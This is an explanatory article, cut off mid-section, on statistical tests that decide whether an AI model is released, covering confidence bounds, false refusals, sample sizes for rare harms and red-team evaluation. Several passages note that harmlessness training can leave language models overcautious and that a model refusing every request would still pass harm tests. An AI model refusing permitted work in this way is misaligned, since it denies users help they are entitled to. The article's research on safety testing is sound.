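# The hidden costs of refusing to deploy an AI model until its safety is demonstrated

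## How a training pipeline can decline to release a model

In machine learning, a training algorithm fits a model to data by searching for the one that scores best on a performance measure an engineer has chosen. Most of these algorithms return a model however little data they had and however badly it may behave. A smaller group ends with a statistical test on data not used in training. The pipeline releases the new model only if the test shows with enough confidence that it is safe. Otherwise, people continue with the old model, a human process or no system at all.

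A rule like this keeps most unsafe models out of use, but it also keeps out some safe ones, so nobody benefits from them. Drug regulators and AI companies with release rules make a similar tradeoff. The tradeoff is easiest to see in a small mathematical setting where both kinds of mistake have exact definitions.

The Seldonian framework provides that setting. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced it in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and published the full version in *Science* as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). It is named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who reasons in probabilities, in a fictional universe where absolute laws had failed to control robots.

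### What the user specifies

In ordinary training, a user who wants to rule out some behaviour usually adds a penalty for it to the performance measure, but has no easy way to find the right size for that penalty. In a toy example from the 2017 preprint, a line fitted to the résumé scores of 1,000 past job applicants predicts the aptitude of new ones. The standard method overrates one group relative to the other by 0.67 points on average, on a scale from about −3 to 3, and more data would not help, because the most accurate line is itself unfair. A penalty can fix this, but one half the right size leaves the gap well above the target, and one twice the right size reduces accuracy unnecessarily.

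The Seldonian framework asks the user for two other things: a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, and a tolerance, δ (delta). The training algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the whole dataset, which the framework treats as a random draw, a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when run on D. A positive value of g means the model behaves unacceptably. For the job applicants, g could be the gap between the two groups minus the largest gap the user will tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. There, g is the average harmfulness of a model's responses minus a harm limit, τ (tau). A second model, trained on human judgements about which of two responses was worse, scores the harmfulness, so "safe" in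 the paper's guarantee means safe by that model's scoring.

The user does not have to know the value of g for any particular model. In an example about insulin dosing, a medical researcher only needs to be able to mark which past blood-sugar records went dangerously low. The algorithm must then determine which dosing rules would cause dangerous lows more often, and its designer is responsible for making sure it does this properly.

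UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account from the university where much of this work began, explains that the requirement is a probability rather than certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

### From data to decision

The pipeline starts by splitting the data into candidate data, used to choose a model, and safety data, used to test it. The proportions vary a lot. One of the regression algorithms in the *Science* paper keeps 80% of the data for the test, while Chittepu and colleagues, in an experiment with 72,000 training samples, reserved 4,000.

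The split matters because a search with access to the safety data would tend to pick a model that looked safe on those data by luck. Suppose an algorithm may return any model that looks safe at level δ on the same data it used for the search. According to Thomas and colleagues, the chance that it returns an unsafe model can then be as high as δ times the number of models in the search. At a δ of 5%, that upper limit reaches 100% with twenty models.

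Next, the pipeline picks a single candidate model. The search considers only models that it predicts will pass the safety test and takes the one that performs best on the candidate data, because the best performer overall would often fail. The prediction tends to be too optimistic because it uses the same data the search is fitting. The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* compensates by doubling the allowance for error at this stage, which it calls a "hack". This adjustment doesn't affect the guarantee, which holds for any candidate provided the search did not use the safety data. A poor choice of candidate only makes the pipeline return no model more often.

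Then comes the safety test. The pipeline runs the candidate on the safety data and computes an upper confidence bound, a value that the true level of harm exceeds with probability at most δ. The usual formula, from Student's t-test, is

upper bound = average harm + t × s / √m,

where m is the number of test samples, s is the standard deviation of their harm scores, and t is a multiplier that grows as δ shrinks. If the bound is at or below the harm limit, the pipeline releases the candidate. If the bound is above it, the pipeline returns No Solution Found, a refusal.

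Suppose a chatbot has a limit of 10% harmful responses and a δ of 5%. That limit is far too lax for a real product, but it keeps the numbers small. If 80 of 1,000 test responses are harmful, the average is 8%. The t-test bound is about 9.4%, which is under the limit, so the pipeline releases the model. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard way to get a bound, gives about 11.9% on the same data, so the pipeline would not release it.

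The two bounds differ because they rest on different assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores within a known range, but it requires a wide allowance. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is almost never exactly true but is roughly true for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation "quasi-Seldonian" and accept that its error rate may slightly exceed δ.

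This procedure satisfies the constraint. It can release an unsafe model only if the model's true harm is above the limit but the upper bound on that harm is at or below it. The bound would then be lower than the true harm, which happens with probability at most δ for a valid bound. A refusal cannot break the constraint, because the framework defines it as safe. Chittepu and colleagues, who give the argument in this form, add the condition, important in practice, that users must keep sending the same mix of prompts after release as the data contained.

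### How to read δ

A δ of 5% means that if the whole pipeline were repeated many times, with a fresh dataset, training and testing each time, at most about 5% of the runs should end with an unsafe model in use. It doesn't mean that a particular released model is 95% likely to be safe, because the randomness is in the data that produced the model, and a finished model either meets the harm limit or doesn't. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain that the guarantee for their own release test likewise isn't a probability about a particular model or a bound on how often released models are unsafe.

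The gap between the two readings can be large. In 1,000 runs, a pipeline with poor training might produce 900 candidates barely over the harm limit and 100 safe ones. The test passes 5% of the unsafe candidates, or 45. If it passes 30% of the safe ones, or 30, then 60% of the 75 released models are unsafe. The constraint still holds, because 45 bad releases in 1,000 runs is 4.5%. If the test passed 90% of the safe candidates instead, the unsafe share of releases would fall to a third. If half the candidates were safe to begin with, it would fall to about 14% even at the lower pass rate. Someone deciding whether to trust a released model therefore needs to know, in addition to δ, how good the candidates usually are and how often safe ones pass.

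### False approval, false refusal and power

The test can go wrong in two ways, which statisticians define relative to a null hypothesis, the claim assumed true until there is enough evidence to reject it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe.

| | Pipeline releases the candidate | Pipeline returns No Solution Found |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate breaks the safety constraint** | False approval (Type I error), probability at most δ | Correct refusal |
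| **Candidate meets the safety constraint** | Correct release, probability = power | False refusal (Type II error), probability = 1 − power |

Power is the probability that a model which meets the constraint passes the test. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), a general treatment, describes a test by two numbers, the maximum allowed probability of each type of error. The Seldonian constraint sets a maximum only for the error of passing a model that should fail.

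The Type I and Type II labels swap if the null hypothesis is reversed, which can confuse anyone reading across fields. In *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011), the null hypothesis is that a solution is acceptable, so rejecting a good one is the Type I error. The preference is still to reject a good solution rather than accept a bad one. The paper gives the example of an aerospace engineer who would rather scrap a working circuit than send a broken one into space.

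Swapping the null hypothesis in an actual release rule has much bigger consequences. Zhang and colleagues consider an update that lowers a model's score by 0.20 when the user will tolerate a drop of 0.05 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the data prove harm lets it through about 56% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for a rule that requires proof of acceptable performance. Noisier measurements also make the first rule easier to pass, so a developer could gain by testing badly. This is a strong argument for requiring proof of acceptable performance, as the Seldonian framework does. However, noise generally makes a good model less likely to pass that rule, which leads to false refusals.

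A test's power depends on the safety margin (how far below the limit the model's true harm lies), the amount of safety data, δ and the choice of bound. In the chatbot example, with 1,000 test responses and the t-test bound, a model passes if no more than 85 responses are harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 7% then passes about 97% of the time, compared with about 74% at 8% and about 15% at 9.5%, although all three models are safe by the user's definition. Hoeffding's bound lowers the cut-off to 61 harmful responses, and the 8% model then passes only about 1% of the time. In return, a model just over the limit passes less than once in 10,000 attempts, far below the 5% false approval rate the user requested. With the t-test, that model passes about 6% of the time, slightly more than requested.

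### The algorithm that always refuses

A pipeline can return No Solution Found for several reasons, and the output does not show which one applies. The candidate model may be unsafe. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as two definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together. Or there may be too little data for the confidence the user wants.

Thomas and colleagues added the "No Solution Found" output so that an algorithm satisfying the constraint would always exist. They set g(No Solution Found) ≤ 0, which counts a refusal as acceptable behaviour. (The 2017 preprint reverses this inequality by mistake.) They consider this assumption reasonable mainly where an existing system can serve as the fallback, such as a doctor's original insulin settings, and concede that the framework may not suit problems that require a new decision.

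As they point out, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns No Solution Found is "trivially Seldonian". Its false approval rate and its power are both zero. An algorithm could also skip the test, release its candidate on a random 5% of runs and refuse on the rest. It would satisfy the constraint at a δ of 5%, because it would release an unsafe model on at most 5% of runs, even though it never looked at any evidence of safety.

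So a pipeline can fully meet its guarantee and still be useless. Under the framework, the designer should also maximise a measure of the algorithm's usefulness, on which an algorithm that always refuses would score badly. This is a sensible aim, but only the constraint comes with a proof. The same problem arises in later work on related rules. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies language-model systems that keep rewriting their own prompts, with a rule that decides which rewrites go live. It reports the improvement next to every measure of safety, "since a rule that never accepts loses nothing and gains nothing". *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a limit on how far a new system may depart from a known safe one, and sets that limit using data from the safe system.

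### Withholding a model and declining a request

A pipeline that returns No Solution Found withholds a whole model before anyone can use it, so every request the model would have handled well goes to the fallback or goes unanswered. People also say that a deployed chatbot "refuses" when it won't answer a question, such as one about making a weapon, but that refusal affects one request from one user, who can rephrase it or ask something else.

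Chittepu and colleagues note that training for harmlessness can leave a model overcautious and unwilling to respond. A model that declined every request would score perfectly on most measures of harm. In the example above, it would produce no harmful responses in 1,000 and pass the safety test, so the pipeline would record a correct release even though the model was useless to users. Only the helpfulness score used to choose the candidate protects against this outcome, and the safety test doesn't check that score.

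## How often a safe model is refused

A model passes the safety test only if its average harm over the m test samples is below the harm limit by at least t × s / √m, a margin that allows for sampling error. A safe model whose true harm is only slightly below the limit will therefore often fail.

### The power of the test

If someone drew fresh safety data many times, the measured average would scatter around the model's true harm with a standard deviation of s / √m. For large samples the scatter follows a bell curve, which gives

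power ≈ Φ(safety margin × √m / s − z_δ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and z_δ is the point that such a draw exceeds with probability δ. When δ is 5%, z_δ is about 1.645, and t is almost the same in large samples.

A model exactly at the limit has no margin, so it passes 5% of the time, which is the false approval rate the user accepted. A model whose margin equals the allowance passes half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for any chosen power:

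m ≈ ((z_δ + z_power) × s / safety margin)².

For 80% power, z_power is about 0.842. The table uses a δ of 5% and harm scores with a standard deviation of 1.

| Safety margin | Samples for 80% power | Power with 1,000 samples | Power with 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 620 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | about 2,470 | 47% | 94% |
| 0.02 | about 15,500 | 16% | 35% |

The margin affects the required sample size far more than δ. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, while cutting δ from 5% to 1% adds only about 62%, and cutting it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the sample by just 2.5. In the earlier chatbot example, with a limit of 10% harmful responses, a model with a true rate of 8% needs about 1,140 test responses to pass 80% of the time, and one with a true rate of 9.5% needs about 21,000.

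False refusals of these borderline models matter because training tends to produce such models where safety and performance conflict. In those cases, the best-performing model that meets the limit usually only just meets it. Thomas and colleagues observed this in their regression algorithms, which, given plenty of data, tended to settle on models just inside the fairness limit.

### Why real pipelines need more data

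The sample sizes above assume a single constraint, a t-test and a candidate that is already trained. Most pipelines need more data than that.

Hoeffding's inequality replaces the t-test's allowance with

range × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

At a δ of 5%, Hoeffding's allowance is about 1.22 × range / √m, compared with 1.645 × s / √m for the t-test. The standard deviation can never exceed half the range, so Hoeffding's allowance is always at least about 1.5 times as wide, and it is usually much wider because most scores cluster in a small part of the range. If the range is ten standard deviations wide, a model with a margin of 0.05 needs about 68,000 samples for 80% power with Hoeffding's allowance, compared with 2,470 with the t-test.

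Thomas and colleagues found a difference of similar size in their simulated job-applicant problem. They ran each version of their algorithm 200 times at each of several dataset sizes, with δ set to 5% and a maximum allowed gap of 0.1 between the groups. The t-test version needed about 10,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of its runs, while the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the limit, but the t-test version also kept its error rate below 5%, so the stricter test added little protection in this experiment.

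That result doesn't settle the choice in general, because the t-test can go wrong when a few very large scores account for most of the harm. A modest sample may contain none of them. Thomas and colleagues suggest a compromise, the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any distribution within a known range, as Hoeffding's does, but also takes the measured spread into account. A learned harm score may have no known range, so someone may have to impose one before either bound applies.

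A similar choice comes up when the harm is hard to measure. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to convert personal data into a form from which no later model could make unfair predictions. Existing theory offered upper limits on the unfairness, but these were typically too loose to certify anything useful. They instead trained an adversary, a model that tries to recover each person's group from the converted data, and tested how much unfairness it produced. This test is easier to pass, but the guarantee now assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one.

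A developer could also ask for a conformal guarantee, which limits the expected level of harm averaged over runs instead of how often a run ends with an unsafe model. Prinster and colleagues, who use conformal guarantees, think high-probability bounds like the Seldonian one are more conservative but protect better against worst-case outcomes. They don't think either type is better in every respect.

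Dividing data between choosing a candidate model and testing its safety also involves a trade-off. Suppose a developer has 10,000 samples, and harm scores have a standard deviation of 1. A model with a margin of 0.05 passes more than 99% of the time if the safety test uses 8,000 samples, but only about 72% of the time if it uses 2,000. However, using 8,000 for the test leaves only 2,000 for choosing the model, so the candidate may be less useful or have a smaller margin. Thomas and colleagues list the best split as an open question.

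Extra constraints make refusals even more common. If a safe model faces five independent tests and has an 80% chance of passing each, it passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires about a 96% chance of passing each test, which takes about 82% more data. Real tests often share the same responses, so their results are rarely independent. If the same unlucky samples cause several failures, the overall pass rate will be higher than 33%, though it can't exceed 80%.

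In return, the extra tests can only lower the false approval rate. An unsafe model still has to pass the test for the constraint it breaks, which happens with probability at most δ, so the tests don't need to be stricter just because there are several of them. The fairness algorithms in the *Science* paper make them stricter anyway. To limit a gap between two groups in both directions, they run one test for each direction and halve δ in both. A model can exceed the limit in only one direction, so each test could have used the full δ. Halving it raises the sample size needed by about 27% at 80% power.

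### Pessimism in the search

A pipeline can avoid many refusals by proposing only candidates that are likely to pass, so the search doubles the allowance for error when it predicts the test result. Without the doubling, the search could choose a model whose margin just equals the allowance. By the power formula, that model would fail half the time even if the search had estimated its harm perfectly. With the doubling, the margin must be at least twice the allowance, and by the same formula a model at that minimum passes about 95% of the time when δ is 5%.

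A search that favors models with large safety margins passes over models with smaller margins, many of which are safe and would have passed the test. Those models are never tested, so they don't count as refusals, but users lose whatever extra performance they offered. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that the pipeline is good at finding safe models, or that it proposes only models with large margins. Telling these apart requires comparing the released models with the best safe model available.

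In 2019, Thomas and colleagues were not sure that a pipeline with this doubling would eventually stop refusing as its data grew. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) contains a proof, for a closely related algorithm, that the probability of returning a model approaches 100% as the dataset grows, provided that some model meets the constraint with room to spare and the paper's other assumptions hold. The doubled allowance still shrinks to zero as data is added, so it only delays the point at which a model is returned. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the sample-size formula suggests that the amount can be very large when there is little room to spare.

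### Experiments with student grades

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from the 2019 *Science* paper. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.27 grade points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms had to keep that difference within 0.05, with a δ of 5%. They reduced it to 0.03 or less, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

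To test this, the researchers left out one student at a time, trained on all the others and predicted the missing student's grades. All 43,303 runs returned a model. This is weaker evidence than 43,303 independent runs would be, because any two runs shared all but one of their training records. It mostly shows that one large dataset was enough for this constraint.

A second experiment varied the amount of training data. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. One definition required that the shares of men and women predicted to reach 3.0 differ by no more than 15 percentage points. For each definition and dataset size, the researchers drew 250 training sets and recorded how often each algorithm returned a model.

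Refusals were common when data were scarce and disappeared as the datasets grew. Thomas and colleagues plot the rates as curves without giving exact figures, but they acknowledge that in some cases the guarantee led to low accuracy and few returned models. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives.

The alternatives always returned a model, and on small datasets it was often unfair. This was true even of two methods judged by the fairness definitions they were built to enforce. On three other datasets, Luo and colleagues found that each of six competing methods either broke the fairness limit at least 10% of the time or made less accurate predictions than theirs. So on small datasets, many of the refusals probably prevented the release of an unfair model.

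It's hard to say how often a safe model is refused, because the experiments count every refusal, whether or not the rejected candidate was fair. The larger runs succeeded, which proves that fair models existed, but a candidate trained on a few hundred records may well have been unfair, in which case the refusal was correct. Measuring the false refusal rate would require checking each rejected candidate against a large separate dataset. The researchers had such a dataset and used it to check the models that the algorithms returned.

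### Experiments with insulin doses

The same paper includes a medical simulation in which a refusal means that the patient continues with the current treatment. Thomas and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. Before each meal, a formula with two adjustable settings determined the insulin dose. A physician had supplied a range for each setting, and each day the simulated patient used a random value from each range.

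The algorithm could replace the physician's ranges with any of 27 narrower ones. With δ set to 5%, it had to avoid increasing low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. With so few options, it could test all 27 on the full dataset instead of splitting the data. To compensate, it made each test stricter by dividing δ by 28. By the sample-size formula, each test then needs about 2.3 times as much data, but none has to be set aside for choosing a candidate.

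Over 200 trials at each amount of data, the algorithm began making changes with as little as one month of records. It made changes frequently from about 75 days and in every trial by about 180 days, and none of its changes increased low blood sugar. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety constraint made a change in every trial. With little data, its changes often increased low blood sugar, but by about 75 days at least 95% of them were safe.

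Thomas and colleagues conclude that there was "little cost associated with requiring a safety guarantee in this case", since the constrained algorithm began to act around when acting became safe. This is fair for the first 75 days. For about three months after that, the constrained algorithm still refused in some trials, although nearly all of the other algorithm's choices were safe by then. Many of those later refusals were probably false. They also left the patient on the physician's original ranges, which included some settings that caused frequent low blood sugar.

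The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured harm. Their main measure counted every reading below the target and gave lower readings more weight. When they counted only the time spent below a danger threshold, the algorithm needed more data before it would make a change, probably because most readings then carried no information. The next section covers an extreme case of this problem, harms that almost never appear in the data.

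In another version, the algorithm had to avoid increasing high blood sugar, and it refused in all 32 trials. The researchers checked the 27 options and found that each would have increased high blood sugar or worsened overall control. Every refusal was therefore correct, so a 100% refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a test is too strict.

These simulations were favourable in some ways. The researchers used a model of a similar patient to reduce the noise in their estimates, and the results were somewhat weaker without it. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so halving that deviation cuts the data needed by three quarters. Tests on ten simulated adults gave the same general pattern, but the researchers did not intend this as a treatment ready for patients.

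### Language models

Chittepu and colleagues call their version for language models HC-RLHF. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that score well on a learned measure of human preferences. Alongside its learned harm score, HC-RLHF learns a separate measure of helpfulness, which it maximises under a padded harm constraint:

average harm + K × s ≤ τ, where K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t / √m.

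B is the number of responses behind each estimate during training, and t_B is the t multiplier for a sample of that size. The first part of K allows for noise in those small batches, and the second is the doubled allowance for the safety test. The researchers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

The padding is much larger than the test requires. With 4,000 safety samples and a δ of 10%, the test's allowance is about 0.02 standard deviations. If B is 32, the number of responses each processor handled per step, the padding is about 0.97 standard deviations. Even if B counts all 1,024 recent scores that the four processors pooled, the padding is about 0.2, or ten times the test's allowance. A candidate that truly met the padded constraint would be almost certain to pass.

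In the main experiment, the researchers ran the pipeline 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 training samples, a harm limit of 0 and a user-allowed failure rate (δ) of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the allowed 10%. However, these trials were less independent than trials on fresh datasets, because the researchers created the training sets by resampling the same data.

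The 30 trials provide little evidence about how well the test works, because no unsafe candidate reached it. A test that passed everything would have produced the same result. The trials also provide little evidence about false refusals, because a limit of 0 seems to have been easy to meet. The baseline method, Safe RLHF, also met that limit in a separate comparison, using the same kind of harm constraint without the padding or the final test.

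That comparison used a larger model, Llama 3.2-3B, and five increasingly strict limits, with one trial at each.

| Harm limit (τ) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The results at −9 and −12 suggest that the padding is useful when the limit is hard to meet. But Chittepu and colleagues point out that a single trial can't establish a failure rate, and it can't establish a refusal rate either. Repeating the trial many times at the strictest settings would show how often safe candidates are refused.

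The padding doesn't seem to have made the models less helpful. When GPT-4o mini compared responses to 100 new prompts, it judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama 3.2-3B more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The result for Qwen2.5-3B, the third model in the study, was similar. This is some evidence that a pessimistic search doesn't reduce performance much, at least for small models under a lenient limit.

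### When an AI model does the scoring

If "safe" means safe in people's judgement, not just by a learned score, a valid test has to allow for the uncertainty added by the scorer's mistakes. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) work out how much harder this makes it for a safe model to pass. They test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit, again with "unsafe" as the null hypothesis.

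Their method combines a small set of responses that people have labelled with a much larger set that an AI judge has labelled. The human labels show how often the judge flags bad responses (its true positive rate) and how often it flags good ones (its false positive rate). The test then converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged responses:

new limit = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × old limit.

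Converting a limit on failures into a limit on flagged responses shrinks the safety margin. Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate and the judge flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. The equivalent limit is then 30% of responses flagged. A model with a true failure rate of 20% will have 26% of its responses flagged, so its margin falls from 5 percentage points to 4.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. By Feng and colleagues' formula, with 10,000 judge labels, 100 human labels and a δ of 5%, this model would pass only about 37% of the time, but it would pass almost every time if the error rates were known. They call this difference the "Oracle Gap". The model would pass about 27% of the time with the 100 human labels alone, so adding the 10,000 judge labels helps only a little. With a poor enough judge, the combined test would be weaker than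 one using only the human labels.

More judge labels would barely change this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Raising the number of human labels from 100 to 400 would increase the model's chance of passing from 37% to about 81%. Feng and colleagues note that a related method, prediction-powered inference, can get more statistical power from the same labels, though it gives less insight into where the judge goes wrong.

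## Why rare harms demand so many tests

For serious harms, a developer would want a harm limit far below the 10% in the chatbot example. At a billion responses a day, a model that fails once in a million responses fails about 1,000 times a day. With limits this low, the safety data will often contain no failures, and someone has to work out what to conclude from that.

A t-test doesn't work when every response gets a harm score of 0. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper confidence bound is also zero and the model passes any limit. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass a test of 20 responses this way about 82% of the time. For pass-or-fail scores, an exact calculation avoids the problem.

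### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the pipeline releases a model only after a clean result, a model exactly at the harm limit must have at most a δ chance of producing one:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

When δ is 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so n must be about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean tests, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. Conversely, after n clean tests, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

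As with the t-test, a stricter δ adds relatively few tests. Cutting it from 5% to 1% requires about 54% more, while a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests because its allowance doesn't shrink when failures are rare. With no failures observed, it needs about 15,000 tests for a limit of 1% and about 150 million for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

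### What the rule does to safe models

The rule of three gives the smallest number of tests that can justify releasing a model at that confidence, but many safe models will fail a test of that size. With 299 tests and no failures allowed, a model that fails at half the permitted rate passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. These percentages barely change with the permitted rate, so a developer who pays for 3 million tests to enforce a limit of 1 in a million is about as likely to reject a safe model. A model must fail at less than about a thirteenth of the permitted rate to pass 80% of the time.

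Allowing a few failures helps, but keeping the false approval rate at 5% then requires a larger sample. The table uses a limit of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Model at half the limit passes | Model at a tenth of the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | about 82% | over 99.9% |

Allowing one or two failures mostly helps models pass if their failure rate is already far below the limit. A model with a failure rate of half the limit needs about six and a half times the minimum sample to pass reliably, which is more than 19 million tests for a limit of 1 in a million. The developer also has to choose the number of allowed failures before seeing any results, because adding tests after a failure would raise the false approval rate.

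An AI judge can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. By the conversion formula in the last section, the judge would flag 1.009% of responses from a model at the limit, compared with 1% from a model that never fails. Telling the two apart with 80% power takes about 7.7 million responses, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. If people check every flagged response, the test needs only about 33,000 responses, including an extra 3,000 or so to make up for the harmful ones the judge misses. The checkers would have about 330 false alarms to read.

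### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looks at the same arithmetic in terms of belief. Take two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at an elevated rate p, or that it fails at an acceptable rate r × p, where r is below 1. A clean result in n tests multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

((1 − p) / (1 − r × p))ⁿ.

With 520 tests, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of half that, the multiplier is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of elevated risk at about 43%. To cut the odds by a factor of k takes roughly

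n ≈ ln(k) / (p × (1 − r)).

If a model's rate of harm is either an elevated 1% or an acceptable 0.5%, it takes 138 tests without harm to halve the odds that the rate is the elevated one, 458 to cut those odds tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold.

The formula can also be solved for the lowest harm rate at which a clean result from a fixed number of tests provides much evidence. Again comparing a rate with half that rate, a clean result from 100,000 tests can't even halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, however varied the prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has good estimates for the most catastrophic ones. If one is, though, no model will pass a pipeline that requires proof from clean results. The developer would need another kind of evidence, which can also be unclear, as in Anthropic's report of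 inconclusive evidence on biological risk (covered in a later section).

The formula also gives some support to test plans that allow failures. If the two hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, seeing no failures in 520 tests favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14. A single failure still favours it by a factor of about 7, because a model failing 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure in 520 tests favours the riskier hypothesis, because even at the higher rate less than one failure would be expected.

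### Comparing two models and certifying one

Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight widely used test suites and found that their adequacy depends on whether the task is comparison or certification. Comparison could mean showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one, while certification means showing that one model's failure rate is below a limit. The safety test in a Seldonian pipeline is a certification.

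At a harm rate of 1%, all eight suites are too small to reliably detect a 50% reduction in that rate. Here "power" means the chance of detecting a real improvement, whereas elsewhere it means the chance that a safe model passes. The suites' power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the best-known collections of harmful requests, reach 22.6% and 18.7%. Power of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

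Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299 clean tests, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. None has enough to certify a rate below 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts about 59% of the time.

The audit assesses the suites' sample sizes. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, although the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. So the percentages don't rank the suites by quality. They describe a test's ability to detect an improvement or a failure, and don't show how many safe models would be denied certification at 299 prompts. By the earlier calculation, most models with a harm rate at half the limit would be denied.

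### When tests are not independent

All these numbers assume independent tests, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model handles one of them well, it probably handles the others well too, so each adds less information. The standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (size of each group − 1) × correlation within groups.

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 88 independent ones. Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly when judging a result with no failures. Under the beta-binomial distribution, the usual choice for this, an AI model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 prompts about 23% of the time, well above the intended 5%.

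What counts as one test also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 covers 328 prompts, with five sampled responses to each, and reports that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so, as Kaur points out, nobody can work out the failure rate per response from it.

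The two rates can differ greatly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that models with similar scores on shallow tests can fail at quite different rates under repeated sampling. Repeated sampling provides information only about the prompts tested, and Broadwater warns that error estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic.

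### More informative tests

Testers can also run fewer tests if each one reveals more. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign, in which an expert keeps adjusting the attack, would succeed against 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would therefore cut the odds that a model has elevated risk by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

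A campaign must be able to distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones. If it would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failed campaign in the first example. Measuring how well a campaign distinguishes the two requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and few companies report results from one. A hundred prompts within a campaign count as one test, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the result of the last.

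### Importance sampling

Other methods come from engineering and physics, where researchers have long had to estimate the chance of events too rare to wait for. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each response a weight to correct for the change:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

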